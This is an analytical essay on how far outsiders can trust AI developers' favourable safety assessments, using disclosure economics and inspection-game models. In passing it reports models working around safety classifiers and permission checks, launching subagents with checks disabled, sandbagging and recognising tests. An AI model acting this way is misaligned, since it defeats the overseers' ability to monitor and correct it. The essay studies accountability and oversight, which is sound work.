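# When to believe AI developers' favourable safety assessments, and what external monitoring adds

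## What developers claim about safety and what outsiders cannot see

Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind train the most capable AI models in use. They test these models for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour, generally before release, and publish their conclusions. A favourable safety assessment is a conclusion that a model's risk is low or that the developer has the risk adequately under control. Governments, customers and the public rely on these assessments because they have nothing better. The developer controls the model and the test results, and employs the staff who ran the tests. It also benefits when the assessment is favourable. The credibility of an assessment is how much it should raise a well-informed outsider's probability that the claim is true.

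In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), Brundage, Avin and colleagues wrote that people outside an AI company are often ill-equipped to judge whether its conduct matches its stated principles. They asked developers to make "verifiable claims", meaning falsifiable statements that people can assess using evidence and argument. They observed that airline passengers trust an aircraft because of the laws, norms and institutions around airline safety, regardless of the manufacturer's publicity. They did not expect proof, and they granted that some important claims cannot be verified at all.

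An external monitor is anyone outside the developer who checks its claims. Evaluators test models, auditors compare claims with evidence or with a standard, and some governments run institutes that do some of both. An embedded evaluator works inside the company, with access to its internal systems and staff. Corroborating evidence is any evidence that does not come from the developer's own report, whether it supports the claim or counts against it.

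Most favourable assessments appear in one of two documents. A system card accompanies a model's release and describes the developer's tests and its judgement of the risk; Anthropic's now run to about 200 pages. A risk report goes beyond a single release and argues for an overall level of risk. The most rigorous ones come close to a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Anthropic opened its report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 this way, stating that it would argue that the risk was "very low but not negligible". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, makes eight numbered claims about misalignment (a model acting on aims its developer did not intend) and then lists the ways they could be wrong.

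### Four kinds of favourable claim

An incapability claim is a claim that the model cannot do something dangerous, such as design a new pathogen. Anyone who gets the model to do it even once, by any method, refutes the claim.

A developer making a disposition claim accepts that its model could misbehave, for example by deceiving its operators, but says that it does not tend to. Testers can only sample the model's behaviour, and they may never think to test the situations that matter most.

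In a safeguard claim, a developer argues that a barrier would stop the harm even if the model were able and willing to help cause it. The barrier may be a filter that screens requests, monitoring, or a limit on who gets access. It has to withstand people who keep trying to break it after release.

A marginal-risk claim holds that a model adds little danger beyond what rival models already create. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, counted thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks in October 2025 and found that at least six, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, referred to risk relative to competitors. A company could use such a claim to relax its own protections once a rival had released a similarly capable model with weaker ones. To justify that, it would have to establish that the rival's model is as capable,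 that the rival's protections are weaker, and that relaxing its own would not meaningfully raise the total risk. Companies often keep their protections confidential, so the developer making the claim often knows no more about its rival's protections than other outsiders do. OpenAI promised in its framework to acknowledge any such adjustment publicly and to stay more protective than the rival. The acknowledgement would tell outsiders that protections had been relaxed, but not whether the comparison behind the decision was sound.

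Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, is a convenient example of a developer's safety assessment. A model with CB-1 capabilities could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training to make a known chemical or biological weapon. A model meets the higher CB-2 threshold if it could stand in for the experts whose scarcity holds back the development of novel weapons. A jailbreak is a technique for getting past a model's safeguards.

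| Anthropic's statement about Opus 5.5 | Kind of claim |
|---|---|
| It has CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities | Incapability (for novel weapons only) |
| It goes out with expanded biological safeguards | Safeguard |
| Internal measures do not show a sustained twofold speed-up of Anthropic's development attributable to AI | Incapability |
| There is no indication that it can develop novel offensive cyber capabilities | Incapability |
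| Its cyber safeguards are comparably robust to those of an earlier model, and Anthropic has found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak | Safeguard |
| The risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment is "low" | Mainly disposition, with incapability and safeguard claims underneath |

The comparisons in the card's executive summary are with Anthropic's own earlier models, which Anthropic can actually inspect, and none of these claims is about marginal risk relative to competitors. On novel weapons, for instance, the company reasons that Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Claude Mythos 5.1 and still had several weaknesses that the company considered disqualifying in that model. The assessment of Opus 5.5 is therefore probably wrong if the assessment of Mythos 5.1 was.

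Several of the statements report that no indication or evidence was found, and their value depends on how thoroughly someone looked. For the research speed-up, Anthropic cites external testing by METR (2026) as consistent with its own assessment. METR, a research non-profit, had ten business days of access for its capability tests and did not set out to verify compliance with any threshold.

The misalignment rating is the hardest to classify because "low" rests on several claims. In the August risk report, which the card cites for this rating, Anthropic claims that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities (an incapability claim), that severe and pervasive misalignment which nobody has noticed is very unlikely (a disposition claim), and that catastrophic harm from such misalignment would be "somewhat likely to be mitigated" (a safeguard claim). The safeguard claim is noticeably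 weaker than the disposition claim, so for this scenario the rating depends more on Anthropic's beliefs about the model's inclinations, which are what outsiders can see least.

In its launch announcement, *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), Anthropic told customers that the model had the best scores to date on its automated alignment audit, and added that its alignment testing "still has limits". Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026) relayed a claim about the model's disposition, that it tried to get round its assigned limits about 85% less often than two predecessors, and a claim about a safeguard, that most cybersecurity tasks are rerouted to an older model. The 85% is a relative figure, so how reassuring it is depends on how often the predecessors tried.

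### What only the developer knows

*Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs* (Anderljung, Smith and colleagues, 2023) argued that good governance needs reliable information about what a model can do, whether it reliably acts as its users and developers intend, and how it affects the world. Much of this information is available only to the developer.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model with different safeguards, states that the company ran most of the evaluations in-house. Readers of any system card see the results that the developer included but have no list of the ones it left out. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) gives several ordinary reasons why safety research stays unpublished: it may help competitors or attackers, it may have national security implications,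 or nobody wanted to write the paper. Outsiders therefore cannot tell from a test's absence alone why it was left out, which makes it easier for a developer to hide an unfavourable result.

Outsiders may also be unable to see how much effort went into each result. Elicitation is the work of getting a model to show the most it can do, through better prompts, tools, further training and repeated attempts. A low score after two months of elicitation is much stronger evidence that the model lacks a capability than the same score after an afternoon, but the two results can look identical in a table.

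The developer also has many versions of the model, including snapshots saved during training and a "helpful-only" version that has no safeguards. In the Fable and Mythos card, Anthropic reports results for the final snapshots unless it says otherwise. Outside testers may have seen a different version, since the company engages them to test different iterations, for example with or without harmlessness training.

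Incidents inside the company can matter more than published test scores. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated 24 July, still described the alignment risk from the company's top general-access model as "very low". By 1 September, in the card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic had changed this to "low". It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after incident disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations. An outsider who had read every published test score could not have made that correction before the disclosures. The September card also reports that, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, internal monitoring caught Mythos 5.1 working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks and, in very rare cases, launching subagents with those checks disabled. This percentage is useful, but it covers only what the monitoring caught,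 and only the developer can say how much the monitoring would miss.

Disagreement among staff is the hardest thing for outsiders to see. A card reports the company's conclusion, and if a member of the evaluation team argued unsuccessfully for a worse rating, outsiders will usually learn of it only through a leak or a resignation. The contents list of the Fable and Mythos card includes Claude's own review of the alignment assessment but has no entry for dissenting employees.

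### What the developer stands to gain

Developers have a commercial incentive to be optimistic about safety, because finding that a model is more dangerous tends to bring restrictions that paying customers notice. Anthropic concedes in the Fable and Mythos card that its cyber filters will block some benign uses, and biologists whose work the safeguards impede have to apply for an exemption. Investors take expected sales into account, so the need for funding creates the same incentive. Competition adds urgency. Williams and colleagues note that protections can be expensive and slow to build, and Brundage and colleagues warned of pressure to cut corners for an advantage. A developer that announces a dangerous capability also gives legislators a reason to regulate it.

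Developers also have incentives to be candid. Delaney and colleagues expected a good safety reputation to attract both customers and the best staff. Williams and colleagues write of a "trust premium", and add that a strong record limits the damage when an incident occurs. A misleading statement can also create legal liability. Developers do sometimes accept the drawbacks of caution. For example, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under a stricter tier of protections (ASL-3) before it had determined whether the model had crossed the threshold that required them.

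Customers and recruits reward a company for appearing safe, but this encourages candour only where a false claim would probably be exposed. A launch brings in revenue at once, while the damage from an exposed exaggeration comes later, if ever. The reputational case for trusting developers is therefore weakest for claims that nobody outside the company can check. The founders' good intentions are not a safe basis for trust either. Delaney and colleagues acknowledged that all three leading companies began with safety among their motives, but left company values out of their analysis, partly because the firms might become more profit-driven as the stakes grew.

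### Four ways an assessment can be too optimistic

The misreporting rate is the probability that a developer whose model is unsafe reports that it is safe. Dishonesty raises this rate, but so do other sources of error. A check's detection power, the probability that it exposes a given false claim, varies greatly with the source of the error.

The simplest case is lying, where the developer knows that its claim is false. Anderljung and colleagues cite tobacco companies, which for about fifty years concealed data showing that their products were harmful. The remedy is access to what the company knew, through internal records, interviews and protected whistleblowers, backed by penalties. Rerunning the published tests may achieve little, because a lying developer can choose tests that the model does pass.

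A developer can report selectively by publishing only true statements and leaving out bad results. To detect this, a monitor needs the full log of tests, including abandoned ones, or a commitment made beforehand about which tests the developer will publish. Unflattering results in a system card are some evidence against selective reporting, though how much is a question for the theory of disclosure. The Opus 5.5 card has a few such results. For example, when tested as an agent without its production safeguards, the model refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of any model Anthropic evaluated.

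A developer can also report everything and still have tested too weakly to find the danger. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz drew attention to a test of whether that model could time harmful actions strategically, in which the model was "under-elicited" badly enough to undermine confidence in the result. Tests can also become saturated, meaning too easy to separate strong models from one another. On a simulated influence campaign, the helpful-only variant of Mythos 5.1 scored within the range that Anthropic associates with its threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because the test appeared saturated and used simulated targets in place of people. Both reasons are fair, but they left the developer to decide how to interpret an unwelcome score.

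A model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently as a result, which is called evaluation awareness. It may also deliberately underperform on a test, which is called sandbagging. Volkswagen built cars that met emissions standards only under test conditions, and Anderljung and colleagues cite this as an example of how formulaic testing fails. An AI model could do the same without any engineer intending it. Anthropic looked for sandbagging in Opus 4.6 by having a model grade 1,000 transcripts from its dangerous-capability tests. Mowshowitz objected that this relies on the model revealing its plan in its visible reasoning. The useful check against weak testing is for capable outsiders to test the model again with more time, better tools and a reason to want to succeed. When weak testing has led to a false safety claim, searching the company's email would turn up nothing, because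 nobody there knows that the claim is false.

A developer can run good tests, report them fully, and still be sincerely overconfident if it concludes more than the tests support. This could be true of Anthropic's claim that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely". Its August risk report supports the claim with four lines of argument, and the company rates the misalignment only "unlikely" on two of them and "somewhat unlikely" on the other two. Together, the four can make a strong case if they are independent, but a much weaker one if they share a blind spot. For example, models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes, a possibility the report lists among its limitations. Anderljung and colleagues suspect that the error is not always innocent, since a company may have an incentive to "put blinders on" and never look for the problem. Correcting it takes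 a reader with no stake in the answer who checks the argument step by step, and a record of how the developer's earlier ratings turned out, rather than more data from the same tests.

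## When a favourable report carries information

Suppose that, before reading anything, an outsider gives a new model an 80% chance of being safe. The developer then reports that the model is safe. How far this should move the outsider depends on how often the developer would have issued the same report about an unsafe model, which is the misreporting rate, m. If developers of safe models always report them as safe, Bayes' rule puts the outsider's new probability at

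0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2m)

The 0.8 is the probability that the model is safe and the developer reports that it is. The 0.2m is the probability that the model is unsafe and the developer still reports that it is safe. A developer that would call any model safe has m = 1, so its report leaves the outsider's confidence that the model is safe at 80%. If m is 0.25, that confidence should rise to 94%, and if m is 0.05, to 99%. The result also depends on the outsider's initial confidence, as the table shows.

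| Belief before the report | After it, if m = 1 | If m = 0.25 | If m = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
| 80% | 80% | 94% | 99% |
| 95% | 95% | 99% | Over 99% |

The likelihood ratio of the report is 1/m, so at m = 0.25 the report is four times as probable if the model is safe as if it is unsafe. In *Good News and Bad News*, the economist Paul Milgrom (1981) defined one observation as more favourable than another if it should leave every reader more optimistic, whatever the reader believed beforehand. He proved that this is equivalent to comparing likelihood ratios. News is neutral if it is equally probable whatever the truth, so a favourable safety report from a developer with m = 1 is neutral, however long it is.

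Outsiders do not know m, and their uncertainty makes a favourable report less convincing. Suppose someone thinks a developer is equally likely to be careful (m = 0.05) or to call any system safe (m = 1). The average is 0.525, so a favourable report should raise this person's confidence that the system is safe to only 88%. If the careful developer were perfect (m = 0), the figure would be 89%, whereas ruling out the careless one would raise it to 99%. A developer that is already careful therefore gains more from showing outsiders that it is careful than from becoming more careful.

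Inspection is one way to lower m. Economists have also studied how informative an interested party's report is when nobody inspects, but their results depend on conditions that AI developers only partly meet. Most of these results concern a sender who knows the truth and decides how much of it to tell, so they apply much better to lying and selective reporting than to weak testing or sincere overconfidence, which raise m just as much.

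### Why silence can be bad news

In *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, Grossman (1981) asked whether a monopolist could mislead customers by keeping quiet. In his example, a seller knows how many apples are in a box that can hold up to 100. He may say as little as he likes but may not lie. If he says there are at least six, buyers should conclude there are exactly six, because with seven he would have said "at least seven" and charged more. If he says nothing, they should conclude the box is empty. A seller who expects buyers to reason this way does best to state the true number.

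Economists call this process unravelling. *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, a set of Stanford teaching slides by Kevin Smith, illustrates it with students whose grade averages are spread evenly between 2.0 and 4.0. Suppose that only students above 3.8 reveal their grades. The silent students then average 2.9, so everyone between 2.9 and 3.8 would look better by revealing. Once they do, the silent students average 2.45, and everyone above 2.45 wants to reveal. This continues until only the worst student has nothing to gain from revealing. In general, if buyers will pay a given price for a product whose seller stays silent about its quality, only sellers whose products are worth less than that price stay silent. Buyers therefore overpay on average unless they assume that a silent seller's product is of the lowest possible quality.

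Milgrom reached the same result with a salesman who has several pieces of data about his product and can conceal any of them but cannot misreport them. If communication costs nothing and the buyer can detect any withholding, the buyer adopts what Milgrom called "extreme skepticism", and the salesman does best by disclosing everything. If this held for AI, a law against lying would be enough. Nobody would need to compel developers to publish particular tests, because omitting a test from a system card would harm the developer as much as reporting a terrible score.

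The argument depends on claims that someone can verify. Grossman contrasted the weight of a diamond, which anyone with a scale can check, with a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, which is too vague to check. Anthropic's rating of catastrophic misalignment risk as "low" resembles the doctor's claim. A score on a named test is closer to the diamond's weight, although an outsider can confirm it only with access to the same version of the model and the same test. Dye's *Proprietary and Nonproprietary Disclosures* (1986) defends the assumption that managers can make verifiable announcements on the grounds that they learn about their firms from reading and drafting budgets. Developers have equivalent material in their test logs and transcripts. Much of the evidence behind a safety assessment can therefore be verified if the developer lets someone see it, but the overall judgement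 cannot.

The argument also needs an audience that can tell when something is missing. Suppose that an unsafe model has a 20% chance of passing any one test and that a safe model always passes. One pass should raise a reader's confidence that the model is safe from 80% to 95%. If the developer quietly ran ten independent tests and published one that the model passed, an unsafe model would have had an 89% chance of passing at least one, so the reader's confidence should rise only to 82%. The published result is true and verifiable in both cases, but readers of a system card would not know that there were nine other results to ask for.

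### Why developers can still keep quiet

Managers often withhold news that they could release without harming the business. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, argued that they do so because investors are not sure whether they have any news. A manager with nothing to report cannot prove it, so a manager with bad news can stay silent and be mistaken for one with no news. Jung and Kwon (1988), in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, developed the model further.

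The size of the effect is easy to work out for a simple case. Let a model's safety be a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and let there be an 80% chance that the developer has evidence revealing the number. The developer wants outsiders to think the number is as high as possible. It will publish anything above some threshold T and hide anything below. At the threshold it must be indifferent, so T has to equal the average safety of the models about which developers are silent. Some of those developers have no evidence, and their models average 0.5. The others are hiding results below T, which average T/2. This gives

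T = (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × T × T/2) / (0.2 + 0.8T)

and the solution is about 0.31. Developers hide every result below 0.31, and outsiders treat all silent developers as though their models scored 0.31. That is unfair to those that have no evidence and generous to those that are hiding something. Silence is also common in this example, at about 45% of cases, and a little over half of the silent developers have something to hide.

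If the chance that evidence exists falls to 50%, the threshold rises to about 0.41. Developers then stay silent in 71% of cases, but under a third of the silent ones are hiding anything, so an outsider who suspected any one of them would usually be wrong. Even if the chance rises to 99%, developers still hide results below about 0.09. This is a problem for safety because the worst results are the last to be disclosed as the chance rises.

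Dye's assumption fits AI developers well for some kinds of evidence and badly for others. Outsiders know that a leading developer tests whether its models can help with biological weapons, so a system card that didn't mention the subject would be alarming. They are much less likely to know whether the company ran a particular experiment on deception or looked into an odd result from training. They may not even know that the model exists. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), a mathematical model of AI companies pacing their development, accounts for this problem by assuming that a firm's internal capabilities become observable only after a delay.

 

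Outsiders can narrow this gap without seeing any findings. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) describes a contract clause that lets a developer block publication of an outside assessment but requires it to disclose the assessment's purpose and dates. Outsiders then know that evidence exists, so in Dye's terms, silence about the findings starts to look bad. Jung and Kwon pointed out that if outsiders learn bad news on their own and managers then release information showing that things are less bad than feared, the managers must have been withholding it. This inference is weaker for an AI developer, which may be able to run a new test within days of an outside report, so the date on the test log matters.

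A developer may also lose something by disclosing. In *Discretionary Disclosure* (1983), Verrecchia assumed that disclosure causes the seller a fixed loss, such as the harm from telling competitors something useful. With safety again spread evenly between 0 and 1, a developer stays silent if its result is below twice the loss. A loss of 0.1, on the same scale as the benefit of being thought safer, hides the bottom fifth of results, and a loss of 0.5 or more stops all disclosure. Smith adds that the loss depends on how the news affects competitors, so a firm readily publishes good news that discourages them but is reluctant to publish good news that would encourage them to expand.

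This condition holds for AI developers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one company's promise to publish its models' capabilities, evaluations and risk classifications while taking care with information hazards and commercially sensitive information. Both qualifications are reasonable, but a developer can just as easily use them to withhold a result that is embarrassing rather than hazardous.

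These models also help readers interpret the unflattering results that developers publish. A developer that cares only about its image would still publish a mediocre result if readers would otherwise assume something worse. In the first example above, it would publish a score of 0.35, because readers would assume 0.31 if it published nothing. Such a result is therefore weak evidence of candour. A score of 0.1 would be strong evidence, because the developer could have looked better by publishing nothing. The low refusal rate that Anthropic published for Opus 5.5 without its production safeguards falls somewhere in between, and is stronger evidence if few readers would have noticed its absence.

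Smith reports that company managers often disclose bad news, and that one statistical study of earnings forecasts found they do so more often than these models can explain. He suggests that managers may want a reputation for being forthcoming, or may fear lawsuits if they withhold bad news. Both motives apply to AI developers when withheld news is likely to be exposed.

### Whether readers are suspicious enough

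Unravelling depends on readers assuming the worst about silence, which real readers may not do. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this with a laboratory game in which one player held private information and chose whether to disclose it to another. The informed players disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Many of the other players were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback. How much the informed players withheld closely tracked how they expected the other players to respond, and those expectations were accurate on average.

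A few trusting readers are enough to stop the unravelling. Suppose everyone knows the developer has evidence and disclosure is free, but half the audience takes silence to mean average safety, 0.5, while the other half reasons correctly. A developer that wants to raise the audience's average opinion of its safety will hide the bottom third of results. If only a quarter of the audience is trusting, it will hide the bottom fifth.

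A government institute that specialises in reading system cards should do better than the players in the laboratory experiments did. Customers and legislators are probably more like those players. Readers of system cards also get less feedback than players in a repeated experiment, who soon learn what was withheld. They may wait years to find out what a system card omitted, or never find out. Specialists can help customers and legislators just by pointing out publicly what is missing.

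### Claims that nobody can check

Economists call a claim cheap talk if the speaker loses nothing by making it and the listener cannot verify it. Crawford and Sobel showed in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) that cheap talk can still carry information if the speaker and the listener want roughly the same thing, but that it becomes vaguer as their interests diverge.

Suppose a regulator wants to permit deployment exactly as widely as a model's safety warrants, with both measured from 0 to 1. The developer knows how safe the model is and wants deployment to be wider by 0.1. If the regulator believed exact figures, the developer would add 0.1 to each, and the regulator would soon stop believing them. The most informative reporting that the regulator can keep believing has only two messages, in effect "below 0.3" and "above 0.3". The regulator permits 0.15 after the first and 0.65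 after the second. A developer whose model is at exactly 0.3 would like 0.4, which is 0.25 away from both permitted levels, so it gains nothing by choosing one message over the other. Every other developer prefers the message that is true. If the developer wants deployment to be wider by 0.25 or more, the regulator learns nothing from any message.

AI developers share some of the public's interests, since a catastrophe would hurt them too, so what they say about safety probably carries some information. Nobody has measured how far the interests diverge, but they are likely to diverge more when a rival is about to release a comparable model. Crawford and Sobel's result is a reason to distrust fine distinctions in particular. If only a developer's judgement separates "very low" risk from "low", a reader should not be much more reassured by "very low" than by "low".

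Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, makes a similar point about promises. She argues that explicit commitments to behave ethically cannot signal ethical intent on their own, because they have to match what the companies that make them actually do. One feature she would examine is fakeability, meaning how easily a company can send a signal without doing the thing it stands for. A company can very easily publish a list of AI principles without following them.

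### Signals that cost something

Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) explained how an action can be credible when words are not. Suppose productive workers are worth 2 to an employer and others are worth 1. A unit of education costs a productive worker 0.5 and anyone else 1. If employers pay 2 to anyone with 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else, a productive worker nets 1.25 with the education and 1 without it. A less productive worker would net only 0.5 with it, so only productive workers get the education. Employers can therefore treat it as evidence of productivity even if it taught the worker nothing.

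The signal works because it is harder to acquire for the people employers want to screen out. Expense alone is not enough. A large safety team costs about the same whether or not a developer's model is safe, so having one is little evidence about the model. Similarly, Anthropic's precautionary use of stricter protections for Claude Opus 4 was good evidence that the company would accept some burden for the sake of caution, but little evidence about the model.

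Inviting hostile testers to publish whatever they find is a better signal, because a developer that expects to fail has more to lose by doing so. A public reward for jailbreaks also costs more if the safeguards are weak. Grossman's argument about warranties is related, although he distinguished it from Spence's. It is hard to verify how well a car is built but easy to see when it breaks down, so a seller can guarantee against breakdowns. A developer could similarly promise compensation for specified failures of its model. This could work for frequent, visible failures, but it would do little for a catastrophe, which might cost far more than the company could pay.

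Rosenstock sees a dilemma in how demanding signals should be. Companies can send undemanding ones without changing their behaviour, while demanding ones might make them uncompetitive. Making signals more demanding also wouldn't solve the problem that a developer may be wrong about its own AI model, whereas a worker in Spence's signalling model knows whether he is productive. A developer that wrongly believes its model is safe will invite the testers and offer the reward just as readily as one that is right. In that case, the invitation is useful only for what the testers find.

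### Choosing the test

A developer can also influence its audience by choosing which test to run, even if it always publishes the result. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) gives the example of a prosecutor who must report the outcome of an investigation truthfully but may choose how to investigate. The judge initially believes that 30% of defendants are guilty, and convicts when guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor can design an investigation that leads to convictions in 60% of cases, even though the judge knows how it was designed.

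The same calculation works for a safety test. Suppose again that the prior probability that a model is safe is 80%, and that a regulator will approve a model only if that probability reaches 95%. A perfect test would pass the 80% of models that are safe. The developer would do better with a test that passes every safe model and 21% of the unsafe ones, because a pass then raises the probability to exactly 95%. About 84% of models now win approval, and the additional ones are all unsafe. Nobody has lied or hidden anything, and the regulator's belief is correct. But the regulator has gained nothing from the test, because at 95% it is only just willing to approve.

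A regulator that demands more confidence gets a better test. If it required 99% confidence that a model is safe, the developer could let through only about 4% of unsafe models, compared with 44% if it required 90%.

Kamenica and Gentzkow assumed that the audience knows how the test works. AI developers have nearly complete freedom to choose the test when it is their own, but the assumption about the audience holds less well. Outsiders often cannot see how much elicitation was done, which largely determines how many unsafe models would pass a capability test. A regulator who thought that a test passed 5% of unsafe models, when it really passed 21%, would be 99% confident that a model that passed was safe, when they should be 95% confident. This can happen without anyone at the company intending it, because staff who stop improving a test once it gives a comfortable answer will produce much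 the same result.

### When the developer reports bad news

A report deserves most weight when it goes against the reporter's bias. Suppose that a developer dislikes reporting danger, and so reports it in half of its unsafe models but only 1% of its safe ones. A favourable report is then about twice as probable if the model is safe as if it is unsafe, and should raise an outsider's probability that the model is safe from 80% to 89%. An unfavourable report is 50 times as probable if the model is unsafe, and should raise the outsider's probability that it is unsafe from 20% to 93%. Courts reason similarly when they accept second-hand evidence of a statement because it was so damaging to the person who made it.

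Anthropic made an admission of this kind when it raised its alignment risk rating from "very low" to "low". That admission deserves more weight than the earlier rating did, but somewhat less than a wholly voluntary one would, because it followed incident disclosures that had made "very low" harder to defend.

Some apparent admissions serve the developer's interests. A developer that announces dangerous hacking abilities is also telling customers that its model is very good with software. It may also hope the announcement will lead to rules that it can afford to follow and smaller rivals cannot. If such motives led the developer in the example to report danger in 20% of its safe models instead of 1%, its warning would raise the probability of danger only from 20% to 38%. Sceptics who call such warnings marketing are making this argument. Whether they are right depends on the warning, but marketing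 is a poor explanation for one that leads the developer to withhold a product it could have sold.

Warnings between competitors are even more open to the same suspicion, because a company that frightens its rival into slowing down gains a lead. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race* (2026) analyses two labs, each with a private system for detecting imminent danger. Each lab decides whether to undertake a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other. In the model, the labs fear losing their place in the race, so they set too high a threshold of risk for acting, and even compelling warnings fail to produce joint action. If a lab discloses evidence selectively to make a warning look more severe, its rival may also stop trusting the evidence they share.

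These results concern an idealised race between two labs and do not establish how real companies would respond. The assumption that rivals would suspect exaggeration is plausible, though, and it means that a developer can be biased towards alarm with one audience and towards reassurance with another. The paper concludes that a warning is most credible when the rival can almost verify the evidence itself. A lab far ahead of its rivals may therefore be the first to see a danger but the least able to convince others of it.

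## How inspection changes what a developer reports

A monitor makes favourable safety reports more credible by exposing some of the false ones and by deterring developers from making them. Take again an outsider who thinks a model has an 80% chance of being safe, and a developer that would call any model safe. If a monitor secretly checks reports and exposes a quarter of the false ones, a report that isn't exposed should raise the outsider's confidence to only 84%. If the developer instead knows about the monitor and therefore reports only one in ten of its unsafe models as safe, the same amount of checking justifies 98% confidence, mostly because the developer makes far fewer false reports.

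Whether a developer would respond this strongly depends on what it stands to gain and lose and on how often the monitor checks. Game theorists call such a contest an inspection game. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) traces the subject to 1960s work on arms control and surveys later uses in auditing and environmental surveillance.

### When lying stops paying

Suppose a developer knows that its model is unsafe. If it admits this, it gains nothing. If it reports that the model is safe and nobody exposes the report, it gains B. If the monitor exposes the report, the developer loses L. The monitor checks a favourable report with probability p, and a check exposes a false one with probability d, its detection power. The developer's expected gain from a false report is

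(1 − pd)B − pdL

which falls to zero when

p = B / (d(B + L))

If the monitor checks more often than this threshold, the developer does better by reporting honestly. With B = 100, L = 300 and d = 0.8, the threshold is about 31%. A monitor can therefore deter lying even if it checks only a third of reports and misses a fifth of the false ones it checks.

*Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (2026) models a similar problem, in which an auditor may check the reasoning behind a proposal, but includes the cost of preparing the report. If convincing false evidence costs the developer 20 more to produce than honest evidence, the threshold falls from 31% to 25%. (The paper's printed inequality gives the cost difference the wrong sign, but its payoff equations imply this result.) A monitor can therefore make lying less attractive by demanding test logs and transcripts that have to agree with one another.

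If detection power d is below B/(B + L), which is 25% here, a developer can expect to gain from lying even when the monitor checks every report. A developer might therefore be honest about the claims that a monitor can test well and dishonest about the others. *Differentially Private Auditing Under Strategic Response* (2026) models a version of this problem, in which an audit service adds noise to its statistics to protect people's privacy and the developer responds to what the noise hides.

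### Why a larger penalty may not reduce lying

So far the monitor's checking rate has been fixed, but a monitor also has to decide whether a check is worthwhile. Suppose a check costs c and exposing a false report averts harm H. If a share q of favourable reports is false, and a check exposes a false report with probability d, the average check averts harm of qdH. A check is therefore worthwhile only if q is above c/(dH), which is 2.5% when c = 1, H = 50 and d = 0.8.

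Neither developers nor the monitor can settle on doing the same thing every time. If developers never lied, the monitor would stop checking, and developers would then gain by lying. If they lied about every unsafe model, 20% of favourable reports would be false, so the monitor would check them all, and developers would no longer gain by lying. There is only one equilibrium, an outcome in which neither side could gain by changing its behaviour alone. In it, the monitor checks 31% of favourable reports, and 2.5% of all favourable reports are false. Since 20% of models are unsafe, this means that developers lie about roughly 10% of unsafe models. No developer has to lie at random, because the 10% can be an average over many developers and occasions.

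| | Original example | Detection power halved (d = 0.4) | Penalty doubled (L = 600) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable reports that the monitor checks | 31% | 63% | 18% |
| Favourable reports that are false | 2.5% | 5% | 2.5% |
| Misreporting rate | 10% | 21% | 10% |
| Checking costs plus unaverted harm, per favourable report | 1.25 | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| The same if the monitor commits in advance | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.18 |

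Halving detection power doubles the share of false reports, but doubling the developer's penalty does not change it. The share depends on when checking becomes worthwhile for the monitor, which the penalty does not affect. A larger penalty would deter developers if the monitor kept checking at the same rate, but the monitor would then find hardly any false reports and check less, until lying became worthwhile again. Doubling the penalty also makes an unexposed report slightly less credible, because the monitor checks less and so exposes fewer false reports.

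Ishikawa and Fontanari (2025) call this the central paradox of law enforcement in *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game*. They model citizens and inspectors who copy more successful peers instead of calculating their best strategy. In very large populations, crime and inspection rise and fall in cycles, average crime stays at the level the paradox predicts, and large penalties can make the peaks of crime worse. In simulations with 1,000 citizens and 100 inspectors, chance fluctuations could eliminate crime. This usually happened when penalties were either very high or barely above the gain from crime, and intermediate penalties did worst. But crime stays gone in these simulations only because nobody is left to copy it. The few companies that develop AI can each start lying again whenever it pays, so the cycles are probably the more relevant finding.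 A monitor that relaxes after several quiet years may do so just before lying increases again.

The monitor can reduce the share of false reports by lowering the cost of checks per unit of detection power. In *Governing AI Forgetting* (2026), which models audits of whether a company has removed data from an AI system as required, the auditor chooses how intensively to look, and looking harder detects more but costs more. In the simple game above, a check with twice the detection power at twice the cost would leave the share of false reports at 2.5%.

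The value of H matters just as much. If a false report could lead to a catastrophe, H might be 5,000 instead of 50, and the share of false reports would fall to 0.025%. But H depends on how much weight the monitor gives that harm. A small institute that gets no credit for preventing disasters, or has only enough staff for a few models a year, may behave as though H were much smaller.

### Committing to inspect

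The monitor can escape the paradox by committing to check slightly more than 31% of favourable reports, whatever it expects to find. Developers then expect to lose by lying, so those who know their models are unsafe stop reporting them as safe. The monitor still spends about 0.31 per favourable report on checking, but it avoids the 0.94 in harm from false reports it used to miss. Larger penalties become useful again, because they let the monitor deter lying with fewer checks.

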